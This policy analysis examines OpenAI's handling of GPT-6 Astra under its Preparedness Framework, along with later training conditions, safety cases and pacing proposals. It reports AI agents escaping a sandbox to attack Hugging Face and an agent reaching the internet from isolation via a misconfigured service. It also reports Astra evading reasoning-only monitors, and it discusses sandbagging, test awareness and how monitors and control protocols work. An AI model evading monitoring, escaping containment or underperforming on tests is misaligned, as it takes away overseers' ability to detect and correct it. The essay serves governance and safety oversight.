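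A mandatory testing rule would probably address sandbagging better than a threshold would. OpenAI could require every capability rating to include an estimate of how far the model could have lowered its score undetected. If the score plus that margin reached a capability threshold, the company would have to gather more evidence or assume the higher level.

The loss-of-control tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework already combine these problems with a model's general ability:

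- **Tier 1.** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted.
- **Tier 2.** The model is broadly equivalent to an expert on long, complex tasks. It reliably evades detection and can, for example, insert flaws into software that survive expert review.
- **Tier 3.** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, beyond the reach of reliable monitoring.

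GPT-6 Astra's results seem to fall between the first two tiers. When told to evade monitoring, it could get past monitors that checked only its reasoning, but usually not those that also checked its actions. The preparedness ratings in its system card cover only the three Tracked Categories.

OpenAI has also begun developing rules for these problems outside both frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing cases, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, the company promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. Such a limit could constrain unreleased models more directly than any Research Category does, but OpenAI did not specify the limit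 in the card or state whether reaching it would stop training.

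## Astra: the first model to reach the Critical level

OpenAI first had reason to apply the halt clause in August 2026, when tests suggested that Astra, its next flagship model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Under the clause, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard of protection. Over the next four weeks, OpenAI stopped some work on Astra, continued other work, restarted the largest training run it had been holding back, and released the model.

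### From the first warning to release

OpenAI reached its initial conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The next day, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

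On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was holding back its largest planned RL run. RL is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of workloads did not and remained paused.

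The large run was still on hold on August 26, and OpenAI restarted it on August 28. The company designated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first public warning.

OpenAI used the words "pause" and "hold" for several different restrictions.

| What OpenAI restricted | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that could run code or use internet tools in research clusters | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Gradually, one workload at a time |
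| RL training on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Between about July 19 and August 4 | Two weeks later |
| Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | August 7 | As each workload complied |
| The largest RL run | Unclear, but before August 18 | August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Unclear | Still on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI explained on September 1 that the large run was for future versions of Astra. Holding it back therefore delayed those versions more than the model that customers received on September 3.

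### When the two-week pause began

OpenAI has not published dates for the two-week pause. The pause was a response to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI began to uncover on July 19. By August 18, OpenAI was describing the pause as finished, so it must have started by about August 4, before OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that Astra might be Critical.

Two other accounts support this order of events. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it imposed strict controls on training after the breach and made its finding about Astra "soon after". Axios reported that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, told the Black Hat security conference in the week of the August 7 announcement that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

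If the pause began as late as August 4, the first Astra results may already have been coming in, and the second half of the pause would have overlapped with the restrictions of August 7. OpenAI's explanations varied. On August 18, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Eight days later, it listed the delay to its RL runs among its responses to the breach, along with quarantining the weights of the model mainly responsible.

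News coverage tended to merge the two causes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* presents the two-week pause as following both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. This doesn't fit the dates, though it is a natural reading of OpenAI's August 18 post, which introduced both developments together.

OpenAI could not have been applying the framework's halt clause when the pause began, because it had not yet found that any model might be Critical. The pause is evidence that the company will interrupt valuable training after a serious accident, but not that it will apply the clause. OpenAI's direct response to the framework's threshold was the narrower restriction of August 7, on Astra work that did not meet the new controls.

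### The evidence for the designation

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can turn unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems into working attacks without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI's most persuasive evidence came from two long trials on real software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools, then supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra could delegate work to up to 64 copies of itself.

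In the first trial, Astra broke through the protections of a widely used web browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in an operating system and use one of them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

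Automated tests supported the same conclusion, though they were less reliable. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

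OpenAI also built 22 challenges around software resembling the components of its own internal systems. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI cautioned that its security also depends on other layers around these components. But less than two months after agents had escaped from one of its sandboxes, the company had a model that was much better at attacking the components it uses to build them.

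Outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%. Astra's successful attacks affected browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, since the two used different targets and perhaps different amounts of computation. But it does show how much the rating depends on the interpretation of "many" and "hardened". OpenAI described complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system, which is a small basis for a claim about many critical systems. A company that wanted to rate the model only High could have cited this limited evidence.

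OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which counts in its favour, but the choice was easier on September 1 than it would have been in early August. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on September 1 that Astra's training was complete, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. By then OpenAI had restarted its large training run and prepared its safeguards for release.

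### Did development halt?

OpenAI continued smaller-scale training throughout August, along with the Astra work that met its new requirements. Forlini reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. On September 1, OpenAI said it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release".

OpenAI does not seem to have thought a complete stop was necessary. On August 7 it described its new measures as steps to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". On September 1 it wrote that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". This fairly summarizes Version 2's general rule on safeguards but leaves out the instruction to halt.

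OpenAI could argue that the instruction never took effect for Astra. The clause applies to models that reach the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out that Astra had done so. By the time OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, the version it was about to release had no training left to stop.

That argument gives too much weight to the date of the designation. Version 2's thresholds describe what a model can do, so a model can be Critical before anyone confirms it. OpenAI had also been more cautious in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence. Applying the same policy in August would have triggered the halt clause 25 days before the designation. OpenAI instead gave Astra a status that Version 2 does not mention, with its strictest security controls but no general halt.

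There were practical reasons not to halt development completely. If testing counts as development, a complete halt would have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to determine Astra's level. It would also have interrupted work to make the model safer, because Version 2 has no exception for such work. Although Version 2 does not give safety work priority, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads into the new secure environments first.

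Internal use also continued. OpenAI restricted use of Astra models at first, then made them widely available to staff as coding agents. Some employees could therefore use Astra while OpenAI was still deciding whether it was Critical. This probably complied with the halt clause, which may not cover ordinary use.

The restart on August 28 is harder to reconcile with the clause than the smaller-scale work, because it was meant to produce more capable versions of a model that OpenAI would call Critical four days later. The more sensible reading of "development" covers both the model that has crossed the threshold and its successors. On that reading, OpenAI needed a Critical standard by August 28. A narrower reading that covers only the first model would exclude the restart, but it would also let a company largely avoid the limit by stopping training on one version and starting on the next.

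### Was there a Critical standard?

By August 7, OpenAI was already sorting Astra work by whether it met "strengthened security control requirements". On August 18, it said it had spent the weeks since the breach defining stronger requirements and starting to implement them. It restarted the large run after "new safety and security requirements were put in place".

This was stricter than the halt clause in one respect, because a workload could resume only after it met the new requirements, not as soon as OpenAI specified them.

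OpenAI did not call these requirements a Critical standard in its August and September posts, and it did not publish them as a single text. The only public descriptions, in blog posts and a system card, explain the kinds of protection OpenAI uses but not how well each one must work. This breaks no promise, but it means outsiders cannot check whether a particular training run complied.

OpenAI came closest to setting a public standard in its September 1 post, in a passage headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". There it requires safeguards against both criminal use of the model and harmful action the model takes on its own. For the second danger, it requires a very high standard of alignment, plus safeguards that can quickly detect and contain misaligned actions, for internal development as well as release. These aims are reasonable, but the passage includes no measure of success,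 and OpenAI published it four days after the large run had restarted.

OpenAI had also stated a condition of its own for that run, saying on August 18 and again on August 26 that smaller experiments would provide more evidence of alignment "before proceeding". It proceeded two days after the second statement. The September 1 post includes encouraging alignment results for Astra itself, but it does not report what the smaller experiments found, explain why they were sufficient for a larger run, or identify who approved the restart. OpenAI had said on August 26 that it was improving its response to incidents, including with clearer rules on who can approve restarting a run.

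OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it released Astra under the existing text, 16 days after announcing plans to revise that text. A new version written in those few weeks might not have been an improvement, because OpenAI would have been drafting the rules while a finished model was up for approval. Keeping the old version let outsiders compare the launch with a text that was more than 16 months old. However, it also meant that OpenAI handled its first Critical model under a policy with no detailed provisions for one.

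### Were the safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI says Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". An internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and leadership then decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. OpenAI published a summary of the report in the system card, leaving out details that might help attackers.

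The evidence on misuse was substantial. In a test of attempts to trick models into prohibited hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, but other systems check the output of the released product. Four private companies tried to defeat the full set of protections and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass.

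OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. It gave the model some of the hardest tasks from the same hacking benchmark and left surrounding infrastructure exposed as bait. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. In a separate test, an automated reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, and the model could stop, look for a safer method or try to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer.

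These are large improvements in the behaviour that had caused the most trouble, but OpenAI designed the tests with that behaviour in mind while it was training its models to avoid it. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of how the bait test related to training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

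All of this supports a decision about release. Version 2 also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, and there is much less public evidence that OpenAI met this requirement. OpenAI has described the controls it introduced for training, but it has not announced an equivalent finding by the Safety Advisory Group that they were sufficient for Astra or for the run it restarted on August 28.

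The evidence for release only partly fills this gap. Refusals do little to secure a model inside the company. The alignment results are more relevant because a well-behaved model is safer everywhere, but they describe Astra at the end of its training and can't show how it behaved in early August, or how a more capable version will behave partway through a new run.

OpenAI may have carefully assessed each of these points without publishing its conclusions, so the absence of a public finding does not prove a breach.

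### How observers judged it

Journalists generally treated the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. Forlini reported in Fortune that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical threshold to work out further safety measures. She wrote that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Axios also said OpenAI was slowing Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing development of one of its own models over cyber risks.

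Both accounts are close to the text but overstate how fully OpenAI complied. The clause calls for a halt, but Forlini's own report lists training and research that continued. She also treated the Critical finding as settled on August 18, when OpenAI was still saying Astra "may" meet the threshold.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. In her view, the aim of pacing is for companies to take enough time, whether by choice or because they have to, to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than wait a fixed period. By that standard, two weeks could be adequate or far too short, depending on what OpenAI achieved in that time.

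Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate. He also saw a practical motive, arguing that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Freedman thought market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment inside a company would determine how long such efforts last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports his and Toner's views, observes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping.

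Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this", according to the technology site tbreak, but added that the details and follow-through mattered. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) raised the question of whether AI companies would slow down if doing so conflicted with their financial ambitions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's conduct makes OpenAI's restraint look more significant. Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of models it could not adequately control, but weakened that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. On August 14, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI could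 have made a similar argument about Astra and avoided considerable delay and expense.

None of the people quoted in this coverage accused OpenAI of breaking the halt clause. The nearest criticism came earlier, when Nathan Calvin and Tyler Johnston suggested that the research model behind the Hugging Face breach was already Critical. If they were right, Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical but not the first to have the capability. OpenAI quarantined the earlier model's weights, a more complete stop than any it imposed on Astra, but it did so to contain an incident and did not cite the framework's threshold.

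OpenAI's handling of Astra is still open to serious criticism. The company suspected from August 6 that the model was Critical, but it continued some of the training and resumed its largest run without publishing a standard or a finding that the safeguards were sufficient for development. OpenAI's best defense is that Version 2 required a halt only for a model that had reached the threshold, and only until the company specified suitable protections. OpenAI had requirements in place and stopped the work that failed to meet them.

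OpenAI's defence probably holds on the wording of the clause, mainly because the clause requires so little. It is less convincing as an account of the clause's purpose. A reader in April 2025 would reasonably have expected OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model while it wrote new rules. Instead, OpenAI carried out something closer to an inspection and continued work wherever it passed. This may have managed the danger better than a total halt followed by a quick restart. It was still the first time OpenAI restricted development because a model might have crossed one of the framework's thresholds.

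### What the beta would have required

The 2023 rule might not have classified Astra as Critical. Its first definition covered flaws in all software, and OpenAI has not shown that Astra can attack all software. Only the second definition, about new kinds of attack, is unchanged in Version 2. OpenAI did not state which Version 2 definition Astra met, but it described the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which mostly matches the first. If Astra met only the first definition, it would have been High under the 2023 rule, and OpenAI could have continued training it without a pause.

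If Astra had met the second definition, the beta would have been stricter at the start. If OpenAI had followed the beta's worked example on the night of August 6, it would have stopped all of Astra's training, including the parts it allowed to continue. The beta also relied on forecasts to give warning months ahead. OpenAI had given public notice in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology, but it first gave public notice about Astra the morning after deciding it could not rule out the Critical level.

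The stop could have been short, however, because safety measures could lower a model's score. According to the system card, Astra with standard safeguards completed only 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a software flaw. A test of that version would almost certainly have produced a score below Critical, and OpenAI could then have resumed training a model with the same underlying ability. The beta also called for alignment evidence of the kind the bait tests provide, though Astra's awareness of being tested makes the results less dependable.

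Release would have been more difficult, because Astra would have had to score Medium or below. OpenAI offers approved security professionals a less restricted version of Astra through its Daybreak Blue programme. That version completed 92% of the same requests for demonstration attacks, so it would very probably have scored above Medium, and the beta made no exception for trusted customers. OpenAI could probably have continued to develop Astra under the 2023 rule, but it probably could not have given defenders the version they are most likely to need.

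## Conditions for continuing a training run since August 2026

Version 2 limits training according to the capability level a model reaches. Since August 2026, OpenAI has announced additional conditions in posts on its website. These conditions apply to research with its most capable models, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category.

### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

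On August 18, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all RL training and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A stricter rule had applied to Astra since August 7, requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran it with tools, including for ordinary staff work.

Under the new system, automated detectors check a model's internal activity continuously and pass possible problems to other AI systems, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If a model has probably breached a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

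The August rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue a run. In June, on-call staff saw no need to stop a run after an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. Under the August rule, doubt would have been a reason to stop it. But the two time limits can add up, so an agent could continue for about an hour after the system first detected it without anyone breaking the rule.

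An early test came on September 20. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes an agent that was supposed to be training on a search task in isolation but exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours.

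That is five times the 30 minutes allowed for dismissing a highest-priority alert. Staff may not have given the alert that priority, so they may have followed the rule. But a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment looks like a clear example of a broken security boundary. Detection worked much better than in July, but the human response was still slow.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. No capability threshold had triggered the pause.

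In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works even on programs that researchers wrote without a way to stop them. This should remove any technical delay, but not the time staff take to decide whether to use it.

Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because an RL run also uses compute to update the model. If inference made up 60% of a run's compute and OpenAI monitored all of it, monitoring would add about 12% to the total. A company racing its competitors would still notice an increase of that size. OpenAI's willingness to accept this overhead is a sign of seriousness, but a company might also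 try to cut it later.

### Safety cases for training

On September 28, during the 11-day pause, OpenAI called for more than monitoring. It wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier RL run, and that this documentation would ideally be a safety case.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning.

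Starting a training run is harder to justify than deploying a model, because the developer has to argue about a model that does not exist yet. The case must therefore cover both how the current version has behaved and what would happen if the next one behaved worse.

OpenAI's guidelines divide the technical part of the case into alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It should show that:

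- people and automated tools have reviewed the training data and corrected tasks or scoring that would reward cheating
- the developer tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response
- several layers of security surround the model, and testers keep attacking them to find weaknesses
- nobody can alter the records of what agents did in training, evaluations and internal use
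- monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time

The last item, an automatic pause, covers alerts that nobody reads, while the August rule covers alerts that staff have read but can't explain. With only the automatic pause, a run could continue as soon as someone acknowledged the alert.

The guidelines also call for a dissent report, in which a colleague looks for flaws in the case and separately estimates the risk. The team running the training must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

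After approval, the senior leader in charge of a run remains directly accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in performance reviews. The company should have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious misalignment incident, it should notify affected third parties quickly and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

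The individual vetoes may be the most important change. The SAG can only advise under Version 2, but under the September guidelines one worried executive could stop a run that everyone else wanted. The head of research and the chief scientist are also responsible for making research succeed, however, so the veto is likely to depend heavily on the head of safety. OpenAI told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Jain should therefore have good access to the evidence, but much of the internal check depends on one person's judgment and standing.

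### Why OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration

OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because, it says, the unexpected complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Engineers can use well-understood physics to calculate the load at which a wing will break, but nobody has a comparable method for predicting what a model will try after another month of RL.

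This describes the problem honestly but leaves the status of the requirement unclear. OpenAI was reportedly already putting the guidelines into practice and expected to keep revising them. A training team might therefore have to produce documents that OpenAI admits fall short of a real safety case, with no published standard for how large a shortfall is acceptable.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that this weakness is serious enough to look for a different approach. Westover criticises a version in which a company must convince outside auditors with its argument before it can deploy a model, and must halt development if it fails. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors would have to rely on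 unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to let work continue. In Westover's view, companies would then take the same risks with the auditors' approval.

Westover's other main objection is that a check on deployment comes too late. Thieves could steal dangerous research before a company deploys anything, and a company that plans to stop only when danger is close may find that stopping takes longer than expected. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection because they apply before training continues and include security.

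The objection about pressure applies more strongly to OpenAI's conditions than to the scheme Westover criticises. That scheme requires convincing outsiders, whereas OpenAI gives the vetoes to its own executives, who decide while an expensive cluster sits idle.

Westover would prefer blunt limits until the science of risk assessment improves. These could include a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power that companies spend on it. Such limits are easier to apply because nobody has to judge an argument about alignment. But they would hold back safe work as well as dangerous work, whereas a good safety case could make it possible to distinguish the two.

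### From research to release

On November 18, OpenAI set out a scheme that covers a model's whole life cycle. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. The table summarises the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI demands |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | No internet connection during training; monitoring of everything a frontier model does; an automatic stop if it reaches the internet |
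| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and company infrastructure | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor; the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as in public products; continued monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | More alignment and safety tests; automated attacks on its protections; a system card; outside testing for the most capable models; investigations of misuse after release |

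If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

During the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Models in training have not been through the safety work or reviews that come before release. Researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than any customer would, and OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

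Once staff start using the model for real work, isolation is no longer practical, because an agent can't fix the company's software without access to it. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring, and tests the model before it leaves the sandbox. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past work in Codex to see how the new model would behave. By default, staff who use Codex must also let an automated reviewer check potentially dangerous actions.

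The scheme defines internal deployment, which OpenAI never did in Version 2. Under the November definition, a model enters internal deployment when any employee uses it outside the research sandbox. The hacking evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach would count as research. OpenAI would still have to isolate and monitor the agents, so whether an evaluation is a deployment would matter much less.

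### How the conditions differ from Version 2

The new conditions supplement Version 2, which still requires a halt at the Critical level.

| | Version 2 | Announced since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When protection during development starts | Security controls at High; safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk at Critical | Monitoring from the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol upward; safety documentation before a frontier RL run starts or continues |
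| Alignment evidence | One of several ways to justify large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Required throughout training, and again before internal use |
| When work should stop | When a model reaches Critical, until OpenAI has specified a standard | When staff cannot dismiss or do not acknowledge a serious alert, or a new problem undermines the safety case |
| Who can stop it | The CEO or a delegate, or the board | Any of the senior leaders who review the safety case |

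A condition tied to the run is harder to miss than one tied to a test result, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities or come too late, while everyone involved knows when a run is about to start. Sandbagging would also matter less, since the model could not avoid monitoring by scoring just below the Critical level.

Whether the conditions apply still depends partly on capability. OpenAI did not explain how it decides whether a model has "Sol capability", and a specialised model could be better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking but worse at most other tasks. The September guidelines similarly depend on which runs count as "frontier". Both cutoffs are lower than the Critical threshold, so misjudging whether a model or run meets them should be less dangerous, but they leave OpenAI some discretion.

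Version 2 had dropped the beta's call for dependable evidence that a Critical model would not act dangerously on its own. The alignment condition reverses that change by requiring "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", even for models well below Critical. OpenAI did not quantify "stronger". In *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, OpenAI describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each method falls short in some way.

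Requiring this evidence is in some tension with admitting that alignment can't be relied on during research. The sensible way to combine the two is to treat poor evidence as a reason to stop, but never good evidence as a reason to relax containment. The September 20 incident supports this approach, because the model used the first gap it found, whatever evidence OpenAI had about it.

Unlike Version 2, the new conditions do not identify a capability at which training must stop until OpenAI has new protections. A company could therefore make a reasonable case for each successive run and reach a level of capability that it would not have approved in a single step.

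### Who can check, and who can refuse?

In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) proposes judging arrangements like these by whether an AI company can show who inside it can refuse a decision, who answers for approving it, and what outsiders can do if they disagree. McKee wants the answers to include a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested.

OpenAI does fairly well on the last two. It has published a 30-minute limit for staff and a 35-second limit for its systems, and it used its power to stop in September. The guidelines also make a senior leader responsible for each run, but they identify that leader by role. OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case or the name of anyone who approved a run.

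It is also unclear how the vetoes fit with the existing chain of command. According to 日本時事新聞, the SAG may examine decisions at each of the November stages, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Under Version 2, the CEO or a delegate makes the final decision. If the head of safety vetoed a run that the CEO wanted to continue, the veto would seem to stop the run, but Version 2 would seem to let the CEO continue it.

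Outsiders have less power. The September guidelines would let the Safety and Security Committee see safety cases and give auditors enough access to verify them. The embedded assessors who arrived in November may see some of the same evidence, but none of these groups has a veto. The public can check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises only when the company discloses an incident, as it did with the September leak.

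A simpler rule would be easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a personal proposal, suggests that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new checkpoint. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The auditor could verify the dates without judging whether the model was aligned. The rule would not limit training itself; annawang decided against blocking the next stage partly because developers might respond by saving fewer checkpoints to test.

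### Has OpenAI revised the framework?

OpenAI has not published the revised Preparedness Framework it promised in August, so none of these conditions is part of the framework's text. The posts on OpenAI's safety news page from October 7 to November 9 include an updated Model Spec and the Control Room announcement, but no new framework. The three-stage scheme followed on November 18, also in a separate post.

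The newer conditions are easier to change than the older ones. Version 2 has an amendment procedure, but OpenAI has published no comparable procedure for a monitoring rule announced in a blog post. The company could raise the capability level at which monitoring starts, or extend the 30 minutes to two hours, and outsiders might not find out.

OpenAI has good reasons to wait until the rules settle before publishing them. The September leak exposed a weakness that a framework finished in August would probably have missed, and a text that needed correcting every month would not be much use. But the company could publish the parts that have already settled, such as the monitoring requirement, and leave the safety-case standard for later.

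OpenAI could also write the conditions into its Frontier Governance Framework, where California law would require it to follow them. Ordinary public statements carry some legal risk too, since the state's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. This risk is a reason to keep existing promises, but it might also discourage a company from making specific ones.

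### A proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's conditions bind only OpenAI, and any delay they cause may benefit its competitors. In an October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI promised proposals for pacing AI development through government intervention and collective action by AI companies.

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and people's capabilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed an exact threshold or said what a developer must do to pass.

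The proposal brings back a capability trigger but bases it on general ability rather than skill in a dangerous area such as hacking. If companies applied it consistently, each could slow down without assuming that the others would take advantage. This requires a measure they all accept. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better prediction. If a model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th of *N* tokens that actually appear, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. Perplexity is attractive because any company can calculate it on an agreed set of texts without deciding what counts as superhuman research or a hardened target.

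Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model far better at completing long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Using other tests alongside perplexity would reduce this problem, but companies would then have to agree on those tests too.

A limit based mainly on perplexity could also lead companies to use more RL. A developer close to the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and look for gains in RL instead. OpenAI has been trying to make that stage of training safer since August.
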